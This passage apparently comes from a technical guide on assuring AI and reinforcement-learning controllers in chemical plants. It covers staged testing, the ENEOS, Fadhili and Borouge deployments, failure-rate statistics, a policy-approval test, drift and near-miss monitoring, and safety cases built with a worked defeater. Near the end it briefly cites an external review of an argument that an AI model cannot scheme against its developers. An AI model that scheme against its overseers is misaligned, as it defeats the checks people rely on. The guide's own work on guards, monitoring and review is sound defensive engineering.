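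Engineers should run the simulations both with the gate on and with it off. If the gate is always on, a policy that constantly proposes dangerous feeds can pass every run, and engineers won't learn how much the reactor's safety depends on the gate.

The simulator needs testing too. In *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety*, Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes (2021) asks developers to fully verify that a simulator is valid before using its data. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a controller that ran stably in simulation and on a real system. Its developers had calibrated the simulator with real data. They also limited the controller to a fixed set of set-points, which made it more stable but left it less room to save energy. The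 real trials started from different states, so their scores were hard to compare. Alternating between the AI and the conventional controller many times would make the comparison fairer.

Tests on real hardware find timing faults that a simulation leaves out, but only if they run long enough. D'Agati and colleagues tested a version counter that repeated after 327 seconds, so a five-minute test would have missed the repeat.

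Running the AI controller alongside operators misses a different kind of error, one that builds up only once the controller's commands take effect. Suppose the AI would hold the feed at 14.5 kg/min while the operator holds it at 14. The reactor stays at 90 °C, and each proposal differs from the operator's setting by only 0.5 kg/min. If the AI were in control, the reactor would settle at 92.5 °C. The next stage therefore lets the AI control the process within a narrow range.

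When something goes wrong, the fallback controller should take over first. The engineers then return to the earliest stage that could have caught the fault, even if the table gives a later one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* allows full deployment only after the team has tested the handover to the fallback controller. On the reactor, 59 successful handovers in a row would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% fail.

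### The ENEOS column

Results from working plants are scarce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on past data. Companies that use reinforcement learning in production usually confine it to one component. In one case, a cooling system returns control to the existing controller when no safe action is available.

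The longest public record of AI control in a chemical plant comes from a butadiene distillation column at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The AI sets two valves that operators used to adjust about every 15 minutes to keep the column's level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

Yokogawa, which supplied the AI, trained it on a simulator. According to a case record from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency, the developers then tested it on a year of real plant data. They also limited its output to the equipment's safe range. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the team examined how the model would have acted during past problems and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions on live data.

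Operators then reviewed the AI's recommendations for six months and typed in the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. At one recommendation every 15 minutes, they would have reviewed about 17,500. This is a stronger test than silent observation because the accepted commands reach the plant. But it provides little evidence of how the plant would have responded to the rejected ones, so engineers should review those separately.

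Direct control began with a 35-day trial, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The plant kept its interlocks, alarms and other safety systems, put rule-based limits on the AI, let operators switch it off, and planned how to respond if it malfunctioned. According to Yokogawa, operators phoned a colleague several times during the trial to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Control Global reports that nobody took over manually.

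After a maintenance shutdown, a new version of the model started in April 2022. It ran for nearly a year before ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023, and the AI has been in routine use for more than four years.

The performance figures all come from the two companies. Yokogawa (2023) reports 40% less steam than under manual control, no off-specification product, and stable operation while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. The steam figure covers only the steam used to maintain the column's level. It comes from a before-and-after comparison, so differences in weather or feedstock could account for part of the saving.

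A Yokogawa vice president told Hydrocarbon Processing, in *The Impact of AI on Industry*, that the company had checked the model against the Japanese government's guidelines. The check was internal, and Yokogawa's project head and the plant's production-engineering manager had both sat on the committee that wrote the guidelines. The guidelines do support the plant's caution. In their example of an AI that optimises operation, they assign the AI no safety integrity level because independent systems keep the plant safe.

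### Fadhili and Borouge

Yokogawa introduced its AI agents for acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in three phases, adding one part of the unit at a time until the agents controlled the core process. It trained them on a simulated plant, evaluated them, and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) reports the companies' initial results: 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less electricity. The companies were still doing a detailed evaluation.

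Adding one section at a time limits the damage from a bad policy and makes it easier to find the cause. But it doesn't test how the agents affect each other until the last phase. For example, it might be safe for one agent to raise the gas flow or for another to cut the amine, but harmful if both happen at once.

Honeywell's system for the petrochemical company Borouge does a broader job, but fewer details about it are public. It monitors a control room at Ruwais in the United Arab Emirates, predicts abnormal situations, and either recommends a response or acts by itself. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) reports that the companies completed a proof of concept after trials in 2025. Honeywell introduced the product in June 2026 and planned to release it commercially in the third quarter (Honeywell, 2026).

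PROCESS Worldwide's *Borouge Completes Proof of Concept for AI-Powered Autonomous Operations* reports Borouge's figures of up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs, but these are potential gains, not measured ones. Honeywell says that in several pilots the system made its predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm, but gives no rate of false or missed predictions. Its announcement doesn't state which equipment the AI may command, how long it ran without human decisions, or which protections stayed in place. Until the companies publish those details, the proof of concept is evidence that the system can run in a live control room, but little evidence about its safety.

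### What failure-free running proves

Even a perfect record proves less than it seems to. If dangerous failures happen at random at a rate of λ an hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n

| Running time without a failure | 95% upper bound, failures per hour | Failures a year at that rate |
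|---|---|---|
| 35 days | 3.6×10⁻³ | 31 |
| One year | 3.4×10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| Four years | 8.6×10⁻⁵ | 0.75 |
| 34 years | 10⁻⁵ | 0.09 |

The 35-day trial is therefore compatible with a dangerous failure every 12 days. The last row shows the lowest dangerous failure rate that IEC 61511 allows anyone to assume for an ordinary control system.

The calculation requires the controller and its conditions to stay the same throughout. ENEOS changed the model in April 2022, so the 35 days can't count towards the new version's record. The years at ENEOS don't count towards Fadhili's record either, because Fadhili's agents use the same learning algorithm but learned different policies on a different simulator.

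The ENEOS record also reflects the combined performance of the AI, limits, interlocks and operators. If a rule-based limit had corrected a dangerous valve position chosen by the AI, the plant would have kept running normally. Only a log of such corrections could show how often the limits had to correct the AI.

Hours of steady running are not independent tests. If a reactor loses its cooling once in ten years, a year of running has a 90% chance of including no such failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that when test runs resemble each other, a record with no failures can give less confidence than a record with a few. A likely reason is that a thousand nearly identical successes may amount to a single test, while a mix of successes and failures at least shows that the runs differed.

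Fault injection provides evidence about rare events much faster than normal operation does. If the controller responds correctly to all 300 simulated cooling failures, engineers can be 95% confident that it mishandles fewer than 1% of them. At 0.1 cooling failures a year, that is less than one mishandled failure in 1,000 years. Showing the same through normal operation would take about 3,000 years without a mishandled failure. The estimate holds only if the simulated failures resemble real ones.

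A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time can cover 34 years of operation in under two weeks, but it measures the controller's failure rate in simulation, which may differ from the rate in the real plant.

With one dangerous failure on record, showing a rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour takes about 54 years instead of 34. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that, after the fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero.

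Suppose engineers want a 95% chance that the controller will handle the next 100 emergencies correctly, and they start by treating every failure probability as equally likely. They need 1,899 successful tests in a row. If test 1,000 fails, they finish after 2,899 tests if they restart the count after the fix, or after about 3,850 if they keep the failure in the record. Counting the earlier failure is better for a learned policy, because retraining to fix one mistake can introduce another.

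### A statistical test for releasing a policy

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, offer a more formal way to decide whether a learned policy is ready. The method tests the policy on a simulated plant under stresses such as sensor noise and delay, and concentrates on conditions where it is close to failing. A neural network then uses the results to estimate p, the share of expected operating scenarios in which the policy would fail. A correction q allows for the network's mistakes. The rule is:

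deploy if p + q ≤ 0.05

reject if p > 0.05

abstain otherwise

If the method abstains, the plant keeps its conventional controller. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of scenarios.

Jang and colleagues tried this on a simulated paper mill and the Tennessee Eastman plant. Of the policies the method approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative in the main comparison. It approved or rejected 88.6% of policies and abstained on the rest. When they adjusted the methods to each decide on 85% of policies, the gap narrowed to 4.8% against 7.2%. The option to abstain mattered most, since removing it raised wrong approvals to 16.4%.

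They also prove that the chance of a policy being both unsafe and approved is at most 10%. This bound is less informative than it sounds because of how the method calculates q.

The correction, q, is the 451st smallest score among 500 calibration policies that the researchers have already classified as safe or unsafe. A safe policy scores 0 and an unsafe one scores 1 − p. If q is above 0.05, the method can never deploy any policy, because p + q exceeds 0.05 even when p is zero.

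If 40 of the 500 policies are unsafe, at least 460 scores are zero, so q is zero and the method makes no correction. Now suppose 60 are unsafe, each fails in 20% of scenarios, and the network estimates all of them perfectly. Each of those 60 scores 0.8, so q is 0.8 and the method never deploys a policy.

In general, the method can deploy a policy only if fewer than 50 of the 500 are unsafe policies with an estimated failure rate below 95%. In that case, wrong approvals among those 500 would stay below 10% even without any correction. The bound holds, but a single calibration can produce both approvals and abstentions only if q is above zero and no more than 0.05. Otherwise, it produces only approvals or only abstentions, so anyone who uses the method should publish q.

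The bound also can't be compared directly with the 4.4% result, because the bound is calculated over all policies tested and the result over only those approved. If the method approved one policy in five, half of the approved policies could be unsafe without exceeding the bound. The bound also assumes that the new policy comes from the same process as the calibration policies. A team that trains 20 policies and submits the best-looking one breaks that assumption.

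None of these percentages is a safety integrity level. The 4.4% wrong-approval rate describes a test for approving policies, not a protection, even though the number falls within the SIL 1 band. The 5% threshold is a better starting point for comparison. A paper-mill scenario lasts eight hours, so a policy that just passes could fail about 55 times a year, or 6×10⁻³ times an hour, which is over 600 times the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

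The comparison is rough, because 30% of the scenarios are deliberately stressful and a failure here means a low combined score for limit violations, worst-case behaviour and recovery time. Most such failures would probably not be dangerous. But even if only one in 100 put a demand on the trip, there would be 0.55 demands a year, over five times the rate the reactor's engineers assumed for the AI controller. The method is useful for rejecting bad policies before they reach the plant. Jang and colleagues recommend then running those that pass alongside the existing controller for a period.

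### Drift, refusals and near misses

A policy that passed every test can become unsafe as the plant changes. In simulations by Jang and colleagues, the rate of wrong approvals rose from 4.4% to 7.2% when operating conditions differed from the tested ones by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Repeated recalibration reduced the rate at 30% to 9.2%, which is still about twice the original rate.

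On the reactor, the feed needed to hold 90 °C is a simple measure of drift. If it falls from 14 to 13.6 kg/min, the cooling is about 3% weaker, and the gate is about to reduce the feed to 12 kg/min under the refusal rule. A thermometer that reads 2 °C high would have the same effect, so the engineers should check both. Plotting this feed daily would show either problem weeks before a check failed.

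The refusal rate can reveal problems that nobody has thought to measure. Suppose the gate normally refuses one command a week. Five refusals in a week would happen by chance about once in five years, so they call for an investigation. Five weeks in a row with no refusals also call for one, because the chance of that is less than 1%. The AI controller might have improved, or a check might have stopped working and started passing every command.

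Near misses are worth counting because accidents are too rare to learn from. The reactor's target is one accident in 50,000 years, so nobody will ever see that rate double. If near misses happen once a month, a year with 24 of them instead of 12 would be hard to put down to chance. For the reactor, a near miss could be any of these:

- the gate refuses a command that would have taken the temperature over 95 °C
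- the temperature passes 92.9 °C, where the fallback controller takes over
- an operator stops the AI, or asks to

The phone calls at Yokkaichi would count under the last of these. Yokogawa attributes them to nerves, and the operators have since become comfortable with the AI. But an unfamiliar valve movement can be a clever move or a mistake, and an engineer has to examine it to tell which. Each near miss should also become a permanent test case in the simulator, so that engineers will notice if a later version of the policy repeats it.

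### Which changes require retesting

The plant's procedure for managing change determines who must approve a modification. The engineers still have to decide which tests to repeat. For the reactor, they could use this table:

| Change | Restart at |
|---|---|
| New weights, a new language model or a rewritten prompt | Simulation |
| New feedstock | Simulation, after measuring how much heat it releases |
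| New type of sensor, a sensor in a new place, or new gate rules | Fault injection |
| New network or control hardware | Hardware in the loop |
| Large repair, cleaned cooling surface or altered neighbouring equipment | Alongside operators |
| Identical replacement for a failed sensor | No stage; calibrate it and compare it with the second thermometer |

Feedstock belongs near the top because a small difference can invalidate the authority table. If a new feed releases 5% more heat per kilogram, the reactor settles at 96.1 °C when fed at 14.5 kg/min, a rate the AI controller may currently set without approval. The cap would have to fall to 13.8 kg/min to keep the old margin. Even if the policy were retrained, the cap would still have to change, because the gate must enforce the correct limit when the policy makes a mistake.

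For learned fault detectors, the Liaison Council calls for new accuracy checks and retuning after every large repair. It also warns that removing or altering neighbouring equipment can affect a detector, because outside conditions such as sunlight and wind strongly affect models in chemical plants. Scheduled checks are needed to catch the effects of ageing, even if nobody has changed anything. The same reasons apply to a controller, whose mistakes directly affect the valves.

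Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says that the ENEOS model could stay in use after modifications to the plant. Its later account describes the new version that started after the shutdown in spring 2022, so the two may refer to different shutdowns. Either way, a policy that still works after one modification may not work after the next, and retesting is the only way to find out.

Plant staff at Yokkaichi say they can go straight back to the current model if a new one doesn't work. Every plant should keep that option, but an old version is safe to return to only if it still suits the plant. If the feedstock or sensors have changed since the old version last ran, it needs retesting too, and the fallback controller should run the process in the meantime.

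## Building the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It must explain how the hazard table, gate rules and test results fit together and why they are enough to show that the AI controller may raise the feed, because they don't show this by themselves. The setting matters because, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the approach succeeds only when the system works in environments similar to those its designers considered.

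### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "no feed command takes effect on a reading more than 21 seconds old". Evidence is an observation that bears on the claim, such as the log of a week's tests on the real gate and network. The argument is the reasoning that shows why the evidence is enough to accept the claim, or why several smaller claims together establish a larger one. Repeatedly dividing claims into smaller ones gives a tree, with one top claim, layers of sub-claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

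Engineers usually draw the tree. The best-known notation for this, the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), came out of Tim Kelly's doctoral work at the University of York in the 1990s, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018) reuses part of his thesis. In GSN, a claim is a "goal" in a rectangle, an argument step is a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and a piece of evidence is a "solution" in a circle. A box with rounded ends holds the context, such as the plant and policy version the case covers. A small diamond under a goal marks it as not yet supported, so a reviewer can quickly find the unfinished parts of a large case.

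*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates safety cases with an explicit argument to the 1970s. In Britain the turning point was the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that operators make their own case for the safety of each installation, and regulations made this compulsory offshore in 1992. The approach suits AI controllers because no set of rules yet specifies what makes them safe.

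### Methods for learned controllers

Engineers can trace each safety requirement for ordinary software to the code that meets it, but a neural network has no such code, so its safety case needs other evidence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides ready-made argument patterns for a machine-learning component and a process for producing the evidence. The process covers the component's role in the larger system, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. For the reactor's policy, the data stage would require the engineers to check whether the training runs included a fouled reactor.

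*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to policies that learn by trial and error, and repeats its warning that an argument about a component means little apart from the surrounding system. York's second method, Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE), starts from that system. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), which builds on SACE, describes eight stages that engineers repeat as they derive safety requirements from the system and its environment. AMLAS might show that the policy chooses sensible feeds at 90 °C. SACE would also cover what the policy does when the agitator stops, and who then runs the reactor.

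Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's own method, is stricter about the argument. They want every step to be deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the parent claim must be true. "The gate caught every fault we tried, so it catches every dangerous command" is not deductive, because the gate might miss a fault that nobody tried. Adding the claim "we tried every kind of fault that matters", which they call a side claim, makes the step deductive. The side claim needs its own evidence and is often the hardest to support.

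Phil Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects that a safety case for a system in the open world can't be deductive, because nobody can predict everything the system will meet. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, reply that it can be, if the engineers list the poorly understood parts as known doubts and monitor or accept them. A chemical reactor is a far more closed world than a city street, so their standard is easier to meet for a reactor.

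Assurance 2.0 also requires a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim could be false or its evidence inadequate. For example, accurate test results for an earlier version of a policy can be irrelevant to the version now running. A recorded run at 97 °C is a more direct defeater of a claim that the reactor stays below 95 °C. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the engineers can show that the defeater is wrong, change the system or the case to deal with it, or accept it openly as a residual doubt. If the doubt is significant and none of these works, the case has failed.

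One way to find weak evidence is to ask how likely it would be if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend measures such as

weight = (P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c))

where P(e|c) is the chance of seeing evidence e if claim c is true, and P(e|¬c) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. A weight near 1 is strong, and a weight near zero is worthless.

Suppose a safety case claims that a reactor's two thermometers are accurate, and the evidence is that they agree. Accurate thermometers agree 99% of the time. If one has drifted, they agree perhaps 5% of the time, so the weight is 0.90. If a single cause has pushed both in the same direction, they might still agree 90% of the time, and the weight falls to 0.05. Agreement is therefore strong evidence against drift in one thermometer but almost no evidence against a shared error. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually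 recommend putting numbers on these chances, and rough labels such as "high" and "low" would reveal the problem just as well.

The Overarching Properties approach comes from aviation, where a product has to have three properties:

- Intent: the specified behaviour is correct and complete, given what people want from the product.
- Correctness: the product does what the specification requires under foreseeable conditions.
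- Innocuity: anything in the product that the specification doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies these to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a failure could be catastrophic. The report was written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) but isn't FAA policy.

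Innocuity caused the most trouble, because nobody can identify the parts of a neural network that its specification doesn't need. Paul and colleagues instead list the ways the network could contribute to an accident and require a safeguard for each. The component had no internal safeguard against the network giving a wrong answer for an ordinary image it hasn't seen before, because the network has no other information it could use to detect the error. The design was therefore changed to use three units, each with its own camera, and the flight management system announces a failure when all three disagree for ten cycles in a row.

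That check works only if the units make different mistakes. The network's mean squared error was 15.7 on night images and between 2.7 and 3.7 on the others, and darkness affects all three cameras. If the three units ran the same network, they could agree on a wrong position and the check would miss the error. Paul and colleagues call the redundancy a simple notional example and do not settle how to assign a failure probability to such a network.

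### Trusting the guard or the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence should not rest on the AI at all. Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates, so engineers of critical systems have always relied on a near-complete understanding of how the design works as well. With no other information, a system that has run for n hours without a failure has about an even chance of running for another n. If engineers already have good reason to think the design contains no faults, the same test record supports a prediction of about 10n more hours without a failure. They can't have that reason for a trained network, because its inner workings are opaque.

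One approach is to rely on simple guards, such as the gate and the trip, which engineers can assure by conventional means. This is hardest to apply to cars, because a guard that has to recognise a pedestrian may need AI itself. In 2018 an Uber test car detected a woman 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, but it kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path.

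A process plant is easier to monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity are enough to monitor the state of a nuclear reactor's core. The example reactor needs even fewer measurements, but engineers can still leave out a crucial one, such as the amount of unreacted feed.

The guards should also form layers that differ from each other. Nuclear plants commonly have three layers: an operational system that runs the plant, a limitation system that keeps it within a safe envelope without stopping it, and a shutdown system that stops it. Only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's full safety target. The limitation system is meant to make shutdowns rare, because they are disruptive and expensive. On the example reactor, the AI controller, the gate and the trip fill these three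 roles respectively.

The opposing view, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, is that engineers should also assure the learned component, through careful training, testing and analysis. Its best argument is that a guard protects well enough only if demands on it are rare. If the AI controller proposed one dangerous command a week, the gate would have to stop all but one in 520 to keep demands on the trip to 0.1 a year. IEC's rules let the engineers claim only that the gate stops nine in ten. To meet the same limit, the AI may then propose at most one dangerous command a year, so the safety case needs a claim about the AI too.

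That claim is modest by the standards of critical systems. One dangerous proposal a year is about 10⁻⁴ an hour, whereas the limit for catastrophic failures in commercial aircraft is 10⁻⁹ an hour. Supporting the claim still takes more evidence than the engineers have. The 3,000 proposals they reviewed with the operators are consistent with a rate as high as one dangerous proposal in 1,000, or 35 of the roughly 35,000 that the AI makes in a year. Showing that the rate is no higher than one a year would take about 105,000 proposals without a dangerous one. A simulator could generate that many quickly, but they would count as evidence only if it resembled the plant.

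Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both perspectives and describe a spectrum between them. For a plant with good instruments, their end of the spectrum, which relies on guards, is the right place to start, with a weaker claim about the AI added so that the guards don't have to intervene too often. Evidence about the AI should be kept separate from evidence about the guarded system, because a controller that is accurate on average can still propose an action that a guard should block. Grosvenor and colleagues make this separation in their design for nuclear reactor control, which they present as a research target. They report the learned model's accuracy separately from how well the checked system keeps within its limits.

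### A case for raising the feed

The short safety case below covers commands that raise the example reactor's feed rate to at most 14.5 kg/min, which the AI controller may issue without approval.

**Top claim:** Feed increases by the AI controller take the reactor above 95 °C no more than once in ten years.

The safety case covers policy version 3.2 with the present feedstock. It applies when the agitator is mixing, cooling water is flowing, the vessel contains no unreacted feed, the temperature is between 80 and 95 °C, and the trip is in service.

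| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Data: the gate's temperature reading is right to within 1 °C, or the gate refuses the increase | Two thermometers that agree; a heat balance that matches the feed; calibration records; trials with faulty thermometers |
| Command: if the reading is right, any feed the gate releases keeps the reactor at or below 95 °C | Heat balance, which gives 92.5 °C at 14.5 kg/min, or 94.7 °C with 3% less cooling; 3,000 simulated runs |
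| Timing: no increase takes effect on readings more than 21 seconds old | A week of tests on the real gate, network and controllers; version check in the controller |
| Refusal: if a check fails or gives no answer, the feed doesn't rise and the plant gets a safe response in time | 300 trials of each fault, including a crashed gate; 59 successful handovers to the fallback controller |

The engineers assumed a rate of once in ten years when they worked out how reliable the trip must be. The safety case applies that rate to 95 °C instead of the trip's 110 °C, so its claim is somewhat stricter than the calculation requires.

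The four sub-claims imply the top claim only when combined with a side claim that a feed increase can overheat the reactor only through bad data, a bad command, bad timing or a failed refusal. The evidence for this side claim is the hazard analysis, and reviewers should spend much of their time on it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to build what the safety requirements specified. They trace all the failures to the requirements themselves. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements didn't deal with a fault in a single sensor.

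### A defeater that succeeds

Reviewers in *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) scored each defeater on whether it stated what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. A reviewer of the reactor's case might write:

- What: both thermometers can read low together without any check noticing.
- Where: the data claim, and the heat balance that supports it.
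- Why: the deposits that foul the cooling surface can also coat the thermometers.

Each thermometer sits in a metal pocket in the vessel wall. Deposits on the pocket slow the flow of heat into it from the liquid, while heat continues to leak out along the metal, so the thermometer reads low. Suppose deposits cut the cooling by 8% and make both thermometers read 6 °C low. At a feed of 14 kg/min, the reactor settles at 96.1 °C and the display shows 90.1 °C.

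The two thermometers agree, and the display matches the 90.0 °C that the heat balance predicts for a clean reactor. The cooling check also passes. It divides the heat that the cooling water removes by the difference between the reactor's temperature and 20 °C. In steady running, the water removes all the heat that the feed releases, however dirty the surface is, so the only sign of fouling is a hotter reactor. The thermometers don't show this rise in temperature, so the check gives almost exactly 100% of normal cooling.

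The AI controller now raises the feed to 14.5 kg/min. The display then reads 92.8 °C, but the reactor is at 98.8 °C. The trip uses one of the two thermometers, so it would not act until the reactor reached 116 °C. The two errors can go undetected without cancelling exactly, because the heat balance raises an alarm only at a gap of about 5 °C.

The engineers could defeat the objection by showing that deposits never reach the pockets. Suppose they inspect the pockets at the next shutdown and find both coated. If deposits build up this far twice a year, the reactor could exceed its limit 20 times as often as the top claim allows. The objection then stands, and more testing of the AI wouldn't help because the fault isn't in the AI.

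The design therefore has to change, so the engineers add a third thermometer in a fitting that lets a technician withdraw, clean and calibrate it every week while the reactor runs. The gate blocks any feed increase if this thermometer reads more than 2.1 °C above either of the others. If deposits grow slowly, the gap reaches 2.2 °C by the time the cooling has fallen by 3%, when the reactor is still at 92.2 °C. Someone then cleans all the thermometers, including the trip's.

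The safety case changes too, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says to expect when engineers address a defeater. The engineers add a claim that the third thermometer stays clean for a week, with inspection records as evidence. The new fitting could leak while the technician withdraws the probe, so it needs its own row in the hazard study. The engineers also record, as a residual doubt, that deposits might form much faster than they have so far.

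### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod inquiry

The people who write a safety case normally want the system to go into service. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes the resulting confirmation bias, in which these writers favour arguments and evidence they already believe, and says it has contributed to severe accidents.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. The Nimrod had a recent safety case that should have exposed this danger, but the contractor had handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that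 the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork.

It is easy to make the same assumption about an AI controller that has run well for several years. One accident can't show how common the problem is, but Greenwell, Holloway and Knight, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, examined three industrial safety cases and found a significant number of logical fallacies. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says research has shown that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

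Independent challenge is the usual remedy, and it does find problems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an external review of Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, checked every element and then criticised each other's work. The team found an incomplete top claim, unresolved defeaters and missing side claims.

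Bloomfield and Rushby note, though, that outside reviewers typically arrive late and only occasionally. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that they may also have to find the argument in hundreds of pages whose authors assumed readers knew the system as well as they did. Requiring the authors to record defeaters from the start helps, because reviewers can then question a list that seems too short.

A plant can measure how well its reviewers find flaws by planting some in a copy of the safety case. Suppose the reviewers find nine of ten planted flaws, along with 18 genuine ones. If genuine flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the case had about 20 genuine flaws, and about two remain.

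Recent tests suggest that how well AI reviewers perform depends heavily on the kind of flaw. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) reports that a language model found nearly all the planted defects, but it also objected to 11 of 112 correct arguments, and its verdict changed on 6.2% when the researchers repeated the same request. Those arguments had three to ten elements, whereas the safety case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider has 506.

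Omissions are harder to find than errors. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) tested an AI assessor on climate-policy studies containing 33 planted flaws. The assessor caught 86% to 91% of the wrong statements but only five of the 11 omissions. It answered "unknown" for the six it missed, which would be a useful warning if reviewers treated "unknown" as a failure, as the gate does. The test was small and its subject is far from chemical plants, but the coated thermometers were also an omission, and a review that checks only the written claims would probably have missed them.

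### When plant data contradict the case

A safety case is a set of predictions about the plant, so data from the plant can prove it wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking lesser claims at runtime as well as the critical ones, and call these checks safety performance indicators. For a self-driving car, the critical claim might be that it doesn't hit pedestrians, and a lesser claim that it stays a metre away from them. If the car repeatedly comes closer than that, something is wrong even if nobody has been hurt.

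For the reactor, each indicator can be tied to a specific loss of authority:

| Claim | Data that contradict it | Effect on the AI controller |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Clean thermometer reads more than 2.1 °C above another | No feed increases until someone cleans and recalibrates them |
| Command | Reactor settles more than 2 °C above the predicted temperature | No feed increases until engineers explain the gap |
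| Timing | One increase takes effect on readings over 21 seconds old | Fallback controller takes over |
| Refusal | Feed rises after a failed check | Fallback controller takes over, or the feed stops if it isn't ready |
| AI proposes at most one dangerous command a year | Two in one month | Back to running alongside the operators |
| Trip is reliable enough | Yearly test overdue | No permission to set the feed |

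A single late or wrongly released command is enough to show that the safety case is wrong, because the design is supposed to make such commands impossible. The case does allow for a few dangerous proposals. If these averaged one a year, two or more would occur in a given month only about once in 300 months, so two in one month is good evidence that the true rate is higher.

Evidence can also expire without anything going wrong. If the trip's single thermometer is tested every two years instead of every year, it alone would fail 8.8 times in 1,000 demands, more than the 6.7 allowed for the whole trip.

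The gate should withdraw the controller's authority automatically, because the reactor can pass its limit in minutes and a monthly safety meeting would be too slow. Before people restore that authority, they have to find out whether the data or the safety case was wrong, and correct the case if necessary.

The case also has to list the version of everything it covers. Zheng and colleagues recommend treating the specifications of a learned component as versioned documents that change along with the model, its training data and the evidence from operation. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that nuclear regulators in Canada, Britain and the United States also want assurance documents that evolve. For the reactor, the gate can enforce this by comparing versions. If the running policy is version 3.3 and the approved case covers version 3.2,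 the AI controller may not set the feed.
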